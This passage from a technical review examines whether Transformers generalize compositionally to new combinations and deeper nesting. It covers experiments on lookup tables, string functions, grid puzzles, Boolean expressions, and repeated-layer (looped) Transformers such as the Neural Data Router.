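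Ordinary Transformers with a repeated layer, trained on the same data for comparison, did well at depth 2 in most cases. At depth 3, their accuracy was 10% to 23% on arithmetic (chance is 10%) and 50% to 61% on logic (chance is 50%). Models with rotary encoding did no better than those with other positional encodings. All these models had trained on one operation nested inside another, so adding nested conditionals to the gCOG training set might not be enough either.

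The successful model has a different encoding from the ordinary ones, but it also restricts attention to the brackets it is working on, keeps every token as an exact symbol, and needs brackets in the input to mark the structure. It is therefore hard to say how much of its success comes from the encoding. The result does show that a very small Transformer, with 280 parameters for the logic task, can learn a procedure that works far beyond its training depth if its design has nesting built in.

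## Do gains on new combinations show that the model composes?

Larger encoders got better at new combinations in gCOG, and the coverage, computation and position-and-training explanations all assume that they did so by combining operators. But a network can also get a new combination right because it is equivalent to something the network has already learned. If that happened in gCOG, the gains at depth 3 are weak evidence of composition, and the contrast with depth 5 has to be interpreted differently.

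If the coverage explanation is right, a large enough network should handle any new combination, even one that does something entirely new, once training has shown each part in enough settings. The structure-building argument also predicts success, as long as the combination has a familiar shape. A network that relies only on resemblance to familiar tasks should fail on any combination that does something new, however short.

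### New sequences with familiar results

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* tests this on functions that change strings of letters. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. Applying filter, then mode, then sort to "banana" gives "aaa", then "a", then "a". Applying mode, then sort, then filter gives "a" at every step. Both orders end in "a", so a network trained only on the first can answer the second correctly without having learned what any of the functions does.

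With "pepper", the first order gives "e", but the second gives an empty string because filter removes "p", the most frequent letter. The two orders are therefore equivalent only for strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel. F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Other equivalences hold for every input. For example, sorting and then taking the mode gives the same result as taking the mode and then sorting.

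The cleanest experiment avoided equivalent sequences of functions. It used six random bijections, lookup tables that give every letter of the alphabet a unique replacement, and applied between two and six of them in a row to six-letter strings. The researchers compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no two that did the same thing. They trained on 80% of the sequences and tested on the rest, which meant 24 training and 6 test sequences at length two, and 576 and 144 at length six.

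The networks were small decoders with three layers, six heads and a width of 120, and they wrote their answers one letter at a time. The direct models, which trained only on final answers, got 90% to 100% of new strings right for the sequences they had trained on. On new sequences, they got none right at any length from two to six. Step-by-step models of the same size were nearly perfect on those sequences.

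Networks with 12 layers and 12 heads followed the same trends, so quadrupling the layers and doubling the heads did not improve performance on new combinations. In gCOG, however, going from one layer to four helped a lot.

The training data contained enough information to work out the missing pairs. Suppose the network never trained on "A, then B", but did train on "A, then D", "C, then D" and "C, then B". If BA stands for the table that applies A first and B second, then

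BA = (BC)(DC)⁻¹(DA)

because the C's and D's cancel. Three familiar tables therefore determine the new one, and with 24 of the 30 pairs in training, such a trio exists for almost any missing pair. The networks never found this solution, or any other that worked.

The researchers then added a seventh function that does nothing and used it to pad all sequences to seven places. "Nothing, A, B" and "A, nothing, B" are different sequences that give the same result. Direct models now got nearly all the new sequences right, although the lookup tables were no easier to combine. With all six tables and one filler, each order of the tables had seven versions, and the networks needed four or five of them in training to handle the rest.

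### How much of the gain is resemblance

Real functions resemble one another to varying degrees, so the researchers built a second dataset from the string functions sort, filter, mode, shift, concatenate and union. Shift replaces each letter with another according to a fixed rule, concatenate joins two strings, and union lists once each letter that appears in either string. The researchers ran every pair of six-function sequences on 1,000 inputs and linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs. Sequences connected by these links formed a class.

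Direct models got 4% right when no test sequence shared a class with a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did. The 1% threshold matters a great deal, as the results for stricter definitions show.

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
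| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

If only nearly identical sequences had counted as equivalent, the measured success rate on supposedly new functions would have been 84%. Most of that success came from test sequences that partly matched training sequences.

However, having an equivalent in training helps but doesn't guarantee a right answer, and accuracy didn't rise in proportion to the sharing. In a second run of the experiment, accuracy was 0.4% with no sharing, 10.0% when half of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, and 78.2% when all of them did. Some classes had only four to six members, which left too few in training.

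This experiment has a weakness that the lookup-table experiment avoids. Sequences in the same class often end the same way. One class of 38 sequences mostly ended with union or concatenate followed by the letter replacement, and one class of 24 ended with union and then concatenate. Withholding a whole class therefore also removes certain endings from training, so part of the drop to 4% may come from poor coverage of those endings.

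Equivalence can also make productivity look better than it is. Direct models trained on string-function sequences of one length did fairly well at nearby lengths, because adding or removing a function often leaves the answer unchanged, but their accuracy fell towards zero at lengths further away. With lookup tables, they failed at every length except the one they trained on, even though padding kept the inputs equally long.

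Pretrained models benefit from equivalence too. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the outputs of computer programs. The model improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function, and only minimally otherwise. The researchers couldn't control the structure of real programs, so they don't claim that equivalence was the only cause.

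### Coverage by position and by pair

The researchers also measured coverage more finely than studies that ask only whether each part, or a connected set of parts, appears in training. Their measure of module coverage shift compares how often each function fills each position in training and in the test. For one position it is

D = Σ P_test(f) ln( P_test(f) / P_train(f) )

where the sum runs over the functions f, and P is the share of sequences that have f in that position. The researchers average D over all positions. If sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and 10% of test sequences, and filter comes first in the rest, D is about 1.76. It is zero when the shares are identical, and infinite if the test puts a function where training never did. A second version of the measure counts pairs of neighboring functions.

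To vary the shift, they favored three of the six functions at each position in training and the other three in the test. At the strongest setting, the favored functions had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. It fell faster with the string functions than with the lookup tables. The researchers attribute this difference to shortcuts that equivalences encourage.

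Such skewed sampling also leaves fewer different training sequences, 50 instead of 360 in one setup. The researchers therefore compared the results with those from equally small but unskewed training sets. On the string functions, the shift still lowered accuracy, though by less.

Coverage matters, but good coverage wasn't enough in these experiments. Direct models scored zero even on the random split of the lookup-table sequences, which didn't deliberately skew any position.

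### Encoders that fail on new pairs

A benchmark of grid puzzles suggests that decoders are not simply worse at this than encoders. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) gives networks a 20-by-20 grid with two colored objects and a code for transformations such as "move up" and "rotate". The network has to classify every square of the output grid, and an answer counts only if all 400 squares are right.

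In each experiment they chose three transformations. They trained networks of about a million parameters on 100,000 examples of single transformations and pairs, holding out one pair or, in one case, a pair and its reverse. In a separate experiment they trained on all the pairs and tested on three transformations in a row. The table shows averages over five choices of transformations.

| Network | Training tasks | New pair | Training tasks (all pairs) | Three in a row |
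|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder | 16.5% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| Encoder adapted to grids | 59.8% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8.3% |
| Encoder with one repeated layer | 81.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% | 7.2% |
| Diffusion Transformer | 44.9% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 7.8% |

The diffusion Transformer fills in its answer over 32 rounds, so it isn't an encoder in the sense used elsewhere in this report. The plain encoder scored zero on the new pair, but that means little because it hadn't learned its training tasks. The other networks' zeros mean more, especially for the encoder with a repeated layer, which got 81% of its training tasks right.

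Systematicity was no easier than productivity here, so the split that Ito and colleagues found isn't universal. If anything, the networks did slightly better on longer sequences. This may partly be because a three-step sequence can have the same effect as a shorter one. For example, mirroring an object twice restores it.

Strict scoring isn't the main reason for the zeros. In follow-up runs with the grid-adapted encoder, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also scored the squares that belonged to objects. The network got only 29% to 46% of them right on the new pair, compared with 80% to 93% on familiar tasks. In one run, 73% of its answers exactly matched what one of the training sequences would have produced, so in those cases it had carried out a familiar task instead of the one it was given. In the other runs, 0% to 17% of its answers matched in this way.

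These follow-up runs also varied the number of different examples from 100,000 to a million, while keeping the total amount of training the same. Accuracy on the new pair never exceeded 0.1%. Increasing the parameter count from 1 million to 25 million made no noticeable difference either, though this comparison covered only networks with repeated layers.

The grid-adapted encoder did much better when all the transformations were simple movements, getting 30% to 51% of new pairs right. None of its answers in these runs matched what a training sequence would have produced, so equivalence to training sequences can't explain the success. Movements are an easy case, because their effects add up and their order doesn't matter.

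### Was the training too thin?

Someone who favors the coverage explanation can reply that these networks saw very few combinations. Three transformations make at most nine ordered pairs, including repeats, so the networks trained on at most eight pairs plus the three single transformations. That is a large share of the possible combinations, more than the 75% at which the image models of Uselis and colleagues did well. But the argument for scale depends on the number of tasks, because memorizing them requires a lot of capacity only when there are many, and a million-parameter network can easily learn eleven separate tasks.

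The network also saw each transformation paired with very few others. If the held-out pair is "rotate, then pad", it saw "rotate" first in at most two pairs, followed either by "rotate" again or by one other transformation. That matters because the image generators of Sethi and colleagues became reliable on unseen combinations only when each shape had appeared in several colors.

The reply also works for the shortest sequences of lookup tables, which had 24 training pairs. It works less well for sequences of six, because the networks trained on 576 of those and still scored zero. But long sequences of lookup tables are hard for other reasons. A three-layer network that applies one table per layer can't apply six. A 12-layer network has enough layers, but it trained only on full-length sequences, and Wang and colleagues showed that such training can give a network no signal when it has found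 only part of the solution.

The best evidence for the reply is that Redhardt and colleagues' hyperteacher students succeeded on unseen combinations of modules. Different choices of modules always gave different functions, so no unseen combination was exactly equivalent to one seen in training. Tasks that shared modules still resembled one another, and the order of the modules didn't matter.

The missing experiment would use many order-dependent functions with no equivalences. Fifty lookup tables would give 2,450 ordered pairs of different functions, and a few layers are enough for a two-step task. If large direct models still scored zero after training on 2,000 of those pairs, poor coverage would be an unlikely explanation.

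### When the parts don't interact

Networks can also do well on one kind of new combination and fail almost completely on another. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) trained image encoders on realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. The encoder had to name both animals and the background, and an answer counted only if all three were right. The test pictures contained new combinations, such as a penguin in a desert when the training pictures had shown penguins only against other backgrounds. The table gives the range for two versions of the encoder.

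| New combination | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 99.8–100% | below 0.01% |
| Animal and texture | 99.9–100% | 53–65% |
| Two animals | 100% | 96–98% |

Brady and colleagues attribute the high score on pairs of animals to the layout of the pictures. The animals never overlap, so each pixel depends on only one of them, and the encoder can treat them separately. Backgrounds and textures mix with the animal, so the encoder has to separate them from it in mixtures it has never seen.

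Generative models did better. A generative model learns a decoder that draws the picture from a separate vector for each animal and the background, and it recognizes a picture by finding the vectors that would produce it. In a method called replay, Brady and colleagues shuffled vectors from familiar pictures, used the decoder to draw the new combinations, and trained the encoder to recover the vectors from the drawings. Accuracy on new combinations of animal and background rose to 83%, or 79% with a less restricted decoder. Replay wasn't possible for textures, so they started from the encoder's estimate and gradually adjusted the vectors until the drawing matched the picture. This also improved accuracy.

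They also give a theoretical reason for the difference. In the simplest case, a picture is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, and

∂²f / ∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0

for the decoder f and any two concepts k and l. This means that changing one concept never alters the effect of changing the other. A designer can build this into a decoder for all combinations at once. The corresponding condition on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible pictures, which nobody knows for pictures outside the training data. This makes the condition hard to build in, but an encoder could still learn it. Brady and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on large image collections did much better on new combinations.

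Replay trains the encoder on pictures of the missing combinations, which the decoder generates. The encoder's improvement after this training supports the coverage explanation more than the generative framing suggests. The original training set held only about a quarter of all the pictures, so thin coverage may have contributed to the encoder's failure.

### Networks that answer the parts but not the whole

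In the pictures, a network fails to recognize parts in a new mixture. A network can also handle every part of a task separately and still fail to put them together. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* found this in networks trained with Lake and Baroni's method. Each training episode has its own small made-up language, in which some words stand for colors and others for functions that rearrange them. The network gets 14 examples and must then answer new phrases. The encoder-decoder Transformer answered 95.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly.

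Increasing the width from 32 to 128 raised accuracy on the benchmark from 22.1% to 93.4%, and doubling the width again added 2.1 points. Extra layers gave no consistent gain. But the benchmark mostly reuses patterns from training. Of its 200 test languages, 178 have a combination of three rule types that also occurs in training, and only one has an entirely new rule type. About three quarters of the training questions involve at most one function.

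The researchers then tested two functions together, one that reverses the order of the two phrases beside it and one that keeps it. The 14 examples showed both functions, including phrases that combined them, and the network reproduced all the examples. It also gave the right answer for every phrase that used the reversing function three times. But it got none right when the order-keeping function came between two uses of the reversing function, and 2.6% right when the reversing function came between two uses of the order-keeping one.

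The researchers also split each of these phrases into an inner part and an outer part, and filled in the correct inner result for the outer part. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases for the first kind of phrase and 100% for the second. On the full phrase of the first kind, 80.5% of its answers matched the result of applying the reversing function three times. The network had applied a familiar pattern, even though it could do each step separately.

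This was a failure of systematicity, because the rule types and lengths were all within the training range. The network doesn't write out the inner result before answering, so it may have lacked the steps to compute that result and then reuse it. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a failure to learn composition at all. Either way, the problem had not shown up in the 95% score on new combinations.

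### Familiar branches in gCOG

Ito and colleagues didn't check gCOG for composition equivalence, so the following analysis is an inference from the benchmark's design, not one of their findings.

In the harder test of new combinations, Ito and colleagues used trees whose operators had all appeared in training, but never in that combination. Five operators can serve as the condition and eight can fill each of the two branches, which gives 320 combinations. But the answer to any item depends only on the condition and the branch it selects.

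A new tree might have Exist as the condition, GetColor in the "then" branch and SumOdd in the "else" branch. When the condition holds, the network needs to do the same thing as for a training tree with Exist, GetColor and a different "else" operator. When the condition fails, it needs to do the same thing as for a training tree with Exist, SumOdd and a different "then" operator. A network that has learned these two cases separately can answer the new tree without handling all three operators together.

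The training set almost certainly contained the familiar paths. Each pairing of a condition with a "then" operator appears in eight of the 320 combinations. If Ito and colleagues had held out a random half of the combinations, the chance that all eight with a given pairing were missing from training would be about 1 in 256.

Two trees with the same condition and the same "then" question give the same answer whenever the condition holds, which may be about half the time. Under the 1% threshold used for the string functions, they would belong to the same class, and similar links would connect trees across the whole benchmark. The depth-3 test is comparable to the string-function test in which every test sequence had an equivalent in training. The largest encoders' excellent scores on the depth-3 test therefore don't show that they could handle combinations that do something new.

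The networks may have a second shortcut. Ito and colleagues describe a program that first chooses the path through the tree, then adds objects to the grid to fit the questions, starting from the bottom. If the program doesn't also place the object named in the other branch, a network could choose the branch whose object is on the grid and ignore the condition. The base networks got many new depth-3 items wrong, so if this shortcut exists, they didn't fully exploit it. Testing the larger encoders on grids that always contain both objects would show whether they rely on the shortcut.

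The simpler test, which pairs single operators with new objects, gives better evidence of recombination. Two of the eight operators, GetColor and GetShape, do have an equivalence there. "Get the color of the red 'b'" is the same question as "get the color of the blue 'b'". But if a network got those two operators right and guessed among the possible kinds of answer for the other six, it would score about 56%:

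(1 + 1 + 5 × 1/2 + 1/100) / 8 ≈ 0.56

All the base networks beat that by more than 20 points, so they must have applied at least some operators to objects that were never paired with those operators in training. This is an easy kind of composition, like the pictures with two separate animals, because finding an object and reporting something about it don't depend on each other.

Familiar paths can't explain everything about gCOG, because they should have helped at depth 5 too. When a depth-5 tree has one conditional nested inside a branch, the other branch holds a plain question, and the path to it has a single condition, as at depth 3. If each condition holds half the time, about half the items follow this path. The networks still scored at or below chance, so whatever they had learned about these paths didn't carry over to longer instructions.

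A stricter test would withhold paths instead of trees. Researchers could remove from training every tree in which Exist decides whether to answer a GetColor question, then test the encoders on those trees. Depth, length and operators would stay the same. If the four-layer encoder still did well, and the grids always contained the objects for both branches, its gains at depth 3 would be hard to attribute to familiar branches.

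## Do more layers, or one layer repeated, reach deeper tasks?

Going from one layer to four did not improve the gCOG encoders' performance on deeper trees, but a four-layer network is still small. If networks fail on deeper tasks because they run out of sequential steps, enough extra layers should help. Other researchers have tested stacks of 24 layers, and have also applied one layer repeatedly, which adds steps without adding weights. The two approaches produced very different results.

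### Nesting and length

In gCOG, a deeper tree is also a longer instruction. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (Zhiyuan He, 2026) separated depth from length using Boolean expressions, where 1 means true and 0 means false. An expression's length is its number of operators, and its depth is its number of levels of nesting. Both (1 AND 0) OR (0 AND 1) and ((1 AND 0) OR 0) AND 1 have three operators, but the first has depth 2 and the second has depth 3.

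The network was a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had to classify each expression as true or false in one pass. Unlike in an encoder, each token can use only the tokens before it. The network trained on expressions with at most five operators, which can be at most five levels deep. The table shows its accuracy on some of the test lengths. Guessing would score 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
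|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

At depth 7, the network did no better than guessing. Among expressions of the same length, the correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline. Among expressions of the same depth, the correlation between length and accuracy averaged only −0.21.

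The second figure understates the effect of length because it leaves out the five-operator expressions and so misses the steepest drop. With nesting fixed at depth 5, accuracy fell from 98% to 57% as expressions grew from five operators to seven. Including the five-operator expressions changes the correlation from −0.31 to about −0.6 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to about −0.5 at depth 5. Beyond seven operators, extra length made little difference, while extra nesting kept lowering accuracy to chance level. Nesting therefore seems to be the bigger obstacle, but some of the gCOG failure at depth 5 could still come from the longer instructions.

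More layers did not help. Networks with four and eight layers differed in accuracy by no more than 1% at every task depth up to 10.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

Zhiyuan He thinks each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. To test this, the study applied a six-layer network's final output step to the last token's vector after each layer, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. The table gives the score for the right answer on one expression of each depth.

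| Depth | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The right answer emerged later for deeper expressions. Two expressions of depth 5 gave almost the same scores, although one had an extra operator. This suggests that the network evaluated the extra operator in parallel with others, without needing another layer.

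These readings are hard to reconcile with the comparison of network sizes, in which the four-layer and eight-layer networks did equally well at every depth. If each layer resolved one level, the four-layer network should have failed at depth 5, and the eight-layer one should have had enough layers for depth 8.

The layer readings are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only five expressions, all of the form "1 OR something", which is true whatever the rest evaluates to. The network could have found the answer from the first value and the last operator without evaluating anything in between. The score also became high at the fifth layer for all three of depths 3, 4 and 5.

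Even if the layers resolve the levels in order, they learned to do so only for depths that occurred in training. No training example requires any layer of an eight-layer network to resolve a sixth level, so the extra layers may never learn to. True-or-false values are also the easiest case for merging neighboring steps, so a few layers should be enough for expressions much deeper than five levels. The size comparison is therefore evidence against a simple shortage of steps and fits better with the coverage explanation.

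This doesn't rule out the position-and-training explanation. The training sets had only 9,000 expressions, and training ended when the loss on in-distribution items stopped falling. Early stopping like this had hidden much of what Transformers could do on COGS.

### Deeper stacks on other tasks

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested deeper stacks on questions that chain made-up facts, like those of Yao and colleagues. The networks started with short questions and moved on to longer ones only after correctly answering 95% of the questions at the current length.

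An ordinary four-layer network could learn questions with at most two or three lookups. Networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers often learned longer questions, as the computation explanation predicts, but none of them could answer questions longer than those they were trained on.

Transformers with more layers usually have more parameters. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* by narrowing the feed-forward step whenever they added layers. In the original Transformer encoder, for example, doubling the layers from six to 12 without adding parameters would mean cutting the inner width from 2,048 to 512. The team trained language models with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on COGS, the task of translating sentences into logical formulas.

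Accuracy on COGS rose with the number of layers up to about four to six and then leveled off, in all three size classes. Most of the gain was on items that test systematicity by putting a familiar word in a familiar role that it had not had in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears as the object of a sentence after appearing only as the subject in training. Even the deepest of the largest models failed on items with new sentence structures, including deeper nesting. Ito and colleagues later found the same split in gCOG, but in the COGS comparison the number of parameters stayed the same, so the gain on new combinations came from the layers.

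Some test sentences in COGS have a new structure but no deeper nesting. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the plate" only describe the object, as in "Emma ate the cake on the plate". In these test sentences, they describe the subject, as in "the cake on the plate burned". Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, trained encoder-decoder Transformers on a variant of COGS. The models got 19.7% of these items right with two layers, 16.2% with three and 19.3% with four.

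Bruns also wrote a program using only operations that a Transformer can carry out, and it got 92.2% right. So a Transformer can represent a good solution, and the difficulty is learning it. The trained networks seem to have learned to treat the noun nearest the verb as its subject. In 740 of the 765 errors where the subject was the only wrong part of the formula, they had picked that noun, such as "plate" in the example above. This was a safe choice in training, where nothing ever came between the subject and the verb.

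The result supports the structure-building argument, since the networks failed on a new shape even though the sentences were not more deeply nested. It also fits the coverage explanation, because the training data was consistent with the wrong rule. But the coverage has to be very specific. When Bruns added training sentences in which a phrase described the person receiving something, accuracy on subjects was 22%, not significantly different from before.

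### Why repeating a layer is different

The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) writes one repeat of a recurrent-depth Transformer as

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

where hᵣ stands for the vectors after r repeats and F is the block, whose weights stay the same. Four layers repeated eight times carry out as many steps in sequence as a 32-layer stack, with an eighth of the weights.

Weight sharing matters as well as the number of steps. In an ordinary stack, training adjusts each layer for its own place in the sequence, so a layer that always does the first lookup never has to learn to do the second. A repeated block has to work at every stage, so anything it learns for one repeat is available in the others. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes this as an incentive to learn a reusable update rule instead of a series of layer-specific steps.

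Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The networks trained on all the facts individually, and on two-step questions that used 95% of them. The test used two-step questions about the other 5%. This measures systematicity because the networks had learned these facts but had never combined them.

An ordinary network with four layers failed completely on the new questions, and so did one with eight layers, however long it trained. A four-layer block applied twice learned to answer them, and one applied four times learned in less than a third as many passes through the data. Inside the eight-layer network, the answer to the first lookup became readable only from the seventh layer on, too late for a second lookup. The repeated block could use the same stored facts the next time it was applied.

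In earlier experiments with two-step questions, models that answered directly could use a fact in the second step only if training had shown it there. Sharing weights across layers can thus replace some of the training coverage that an ordinary stack needs. It doesn't always do so. In the COGITAO grid puzzles, an encoder with a repeated layer failed on almost every new pair.

### The Neural Data Router

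Repeated layers had already produced a notable result on deeper tasks in 2021. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) trained encoders to apply a series of lookup tables to one of eight symbols, with one to five tables in the training examples and nine or ten in the test examples. It also used nested arithmetic and ListOps, which nests operations such as "maximum" and "median". For both, it trained on depths up to 5 and tested on depths 7 and 8.

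| Encoder with a repeated layer | Lookup tables, in order | Lookup tables, in reverse | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13% | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| Relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With absolute positions, the ordinary repeated layer was at chance on the lookup tables, which is 12.5%. The Neural Data Router adds two things to it. The first is a gate that lets a token skip a step:

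new vector = g × proposed update + (1 − g) × old vector

When the gate g is close to zero, the token keeps its old vector, so an operation can stay unchanged until the results it needs are ready. The gates start out nearly closed, at about 0.05.

The second addition makes attention favor the nearest match. The network computes the probability that each token matches, then lowers it if a closer token also matches. If two tokens each match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The network then doesn't have to learn exact distances, which change when the input gets longer.

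Csordás and colleagues also argue that if a network has fewer steps than the task's longest chain of operations, it has to combine several operations in one layer, which makes the procedure it learns more specialized and harder to reuse.

The Neural Data Router is good evidence that an encoder can learn a procedure that extends to deeper tasks. Every row of the table used the same training data, so coverage alone can't explain the differences between rows. The results support the computation explanation, especially the claim that an ordinary Transformer lacks something it needs to build deeper structures. They also support the position-and-training explanation, since relative positions alone raised accuracy on arithmetic from 47% to 77%. But unlike gCOG's training sets, these contained every depth from 1 to 5, with many operations applied to the results of others.

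### Going beyond the training length

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a repeated layer with an ordinary stack of layers that used about the same amount of computation in training. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different color, and pairs of them swap balls. The network gets the starting colors and the list of swaps, and has to say who holds which ball at the end. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps.

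The repeated network applied a single layer as many times as there were swaps, while the ordinary network had seven layers. Both got every item right within the training range. On 11 to 19 swaps, the repeated network got 90.6% of items completely right and the ordinary network got 28.1%. On 20 to 40 swaps, they got 4.6% and 0%, and on 40 to 80 swaps both scored about zero.

Jung and colleagues then varied the size of both kinds of network. The parameter counts of the two ordinary stacks below are estimated from the size of one layer.

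| Network | Width | Parameters | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 separate layers | 128 | 1.4 million | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| 12 separate layers | 256 | 9.6 million | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 layer, repeated | 128 | 0.24 million | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 layers, repeated | 128 | 0.83 million | 98.2% | 23.1% |
| 1 layer, repeated | 256 | 0.94 million | 96.4% | 12.1% |
| 4 layers, repeated | 256 | 3.3 million | 99.4% | 35.1% |
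| 1 layer, repeated | 512 | 3.7 million | 98.0% | 15.1% |

So size can help with productivity when the extra weights go into a block that the network reuses. Adding layers to the block helped more than widening it. A repeated block of four layers of width 128 did about twice as well on 20 to 40 swaps as one repeated layer of width 256, even though it had slightly fewer parameters.

The repeated layer ran 15 times on 15 swaps while the ordinary stack still had seven layers, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of shared weights from that of extra steps. But the 12-layer stack probably didn't fail for lack of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer network tracked about 23 shuffles, so 12 layers should be enough for 11 to 19 swaps, even at half the width. More likely, the stacks had learned a procedure that worked only up to 10 swaps.

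Positional encoding mattered even with a repeated layer. The 90.6% came from a network without one, and adding absolute positions cut accuracy to 18.0%, as the position-and-training explanation would predict. Unlike an encoder, these networks could do without positional encoding because each token used only the tokens before it, which conveys the order indirectly. The input format mattered too. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence instead of a single token, and used absolute positions, accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps was 0.3%.

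Kohli and colleagues give clearer evidence that a repeated block needs extra steps to go deeper. They trained a four-layer block on questions of up to 12 lookups. These networks did badly on longer questions when they used the same number of repeats as in training, but improved when given more. A block trained with six repeats reached 14 lookups, and one trained with eight reached 19. The weights didn't change, so the networks must already have learned a reusable step, and the sequential-steps argument is right here only because they had.

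When Kohli and colleagues used six or eight layers in this block instead of four, they found no consistent increase in the ratio between the longest questions the network could answer and the longest it had trained on. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on swaps, because Jung and colleagues kept the training length fixed. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, a network that learned longer questions also trained on longer ones, so it could answer longer questions while the ratio stayed the same.

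An earlier version of the experiment gave much better results because its dataset allowed a shortcut. Networks trained on up to 40 lookups did well on 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state with those from another question, they found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. Different starting points often led to the same place, so the end of the question nearly determined the answer. To remove the shortcut, they rebuilt the dataset so that no relation linked two entities to the same one. The results on longer chains above come from the rebuilt dataset. The earlier scores are another case of composition equivalence making productivity look better than it is.

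### Why repeated layers break down

The repeated networks went further than the ordinary ones but still failed eventually. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain one way this can happen, using a simplified network that has to find out which points in a graph are connected. It has a single attention layer without softmax or a feed-forward step. After t repeats, its state is

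Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

P is a matrix that passes information from each point to its neighbors, and raising it to the power m passes the information on m times. Each repeat therefore triples the number of steps. E is a matrix whose entries are all equal, as if every point were equally connected to every other. The network learns the number γ.

If γ is exactly 1, E cancels out and only the information about the graph remains. But after the number of repeats used in training, the information hasn't quite finished spreading, and making γ slightly smaller than 1 can lower the training error. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the graph information is 0.88 after three repeats, 0.03 after six and 0.00002 after seven. As this factor shrinks, the network starts to predict connections that don't exist.

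This leaves a limited range of useful repeats. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three repeats on paths of four points. With six repeats, it worked out all the connections in two separate paths of 16 points, but it failed with fewer or more. Training with more repeats brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range. The upper limit comes from what training optimizes, because the same network with γ = 1 would have no such limit. This supports the position-and-training explanation in a setting where the network clearly has enough steps.

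Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal workings of repeated networks trained on chains of up to 11 lookups. In one design, the token that collects the answer holds the current entity, and its attention moves to the next relation with each repeat. This still works at positions that never occurred in training, which is direct evidence that the network has learned a reusable step.

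On much longer inputs, the vector that holds the current entity degrades. For inputs of 30 tokens, the network got only 5.5% of lookups right at positions 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced this vector with the one from a 20-token version of the same question, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network could still do the lookups, but the vector it was using had degraded. A separate signal marking which relation comes next also weakened at later positions.

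The networks rarely recover from a mistake, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 2% chance of error and the network never corrects itself, 55% of 30-step chains come out right, and 30% of 60-step chains. This is a different problem from having too few steps, and running the block more often makes it worse.

Correct answers on longer chains don't prove that the network followed every step. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks multiplies the current number by the next one in the input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and the next number is 10, the result depends only on the current number's remainder after division by 5, so the network doesn't need the exact number. The first design handled longer chains for all five non-prime values of M, where steps often lose information this way, but for only one of the three primes. In some of the successful cases, the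 early intermediate results were barely readable inside the network.

The breakdown can be avoided. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained encoders to simulate Rule 30, which updates a row of 64 cells that are each on or off. A cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Each repeat of the layer corresponded to one update, and training covered one to 12 updates.

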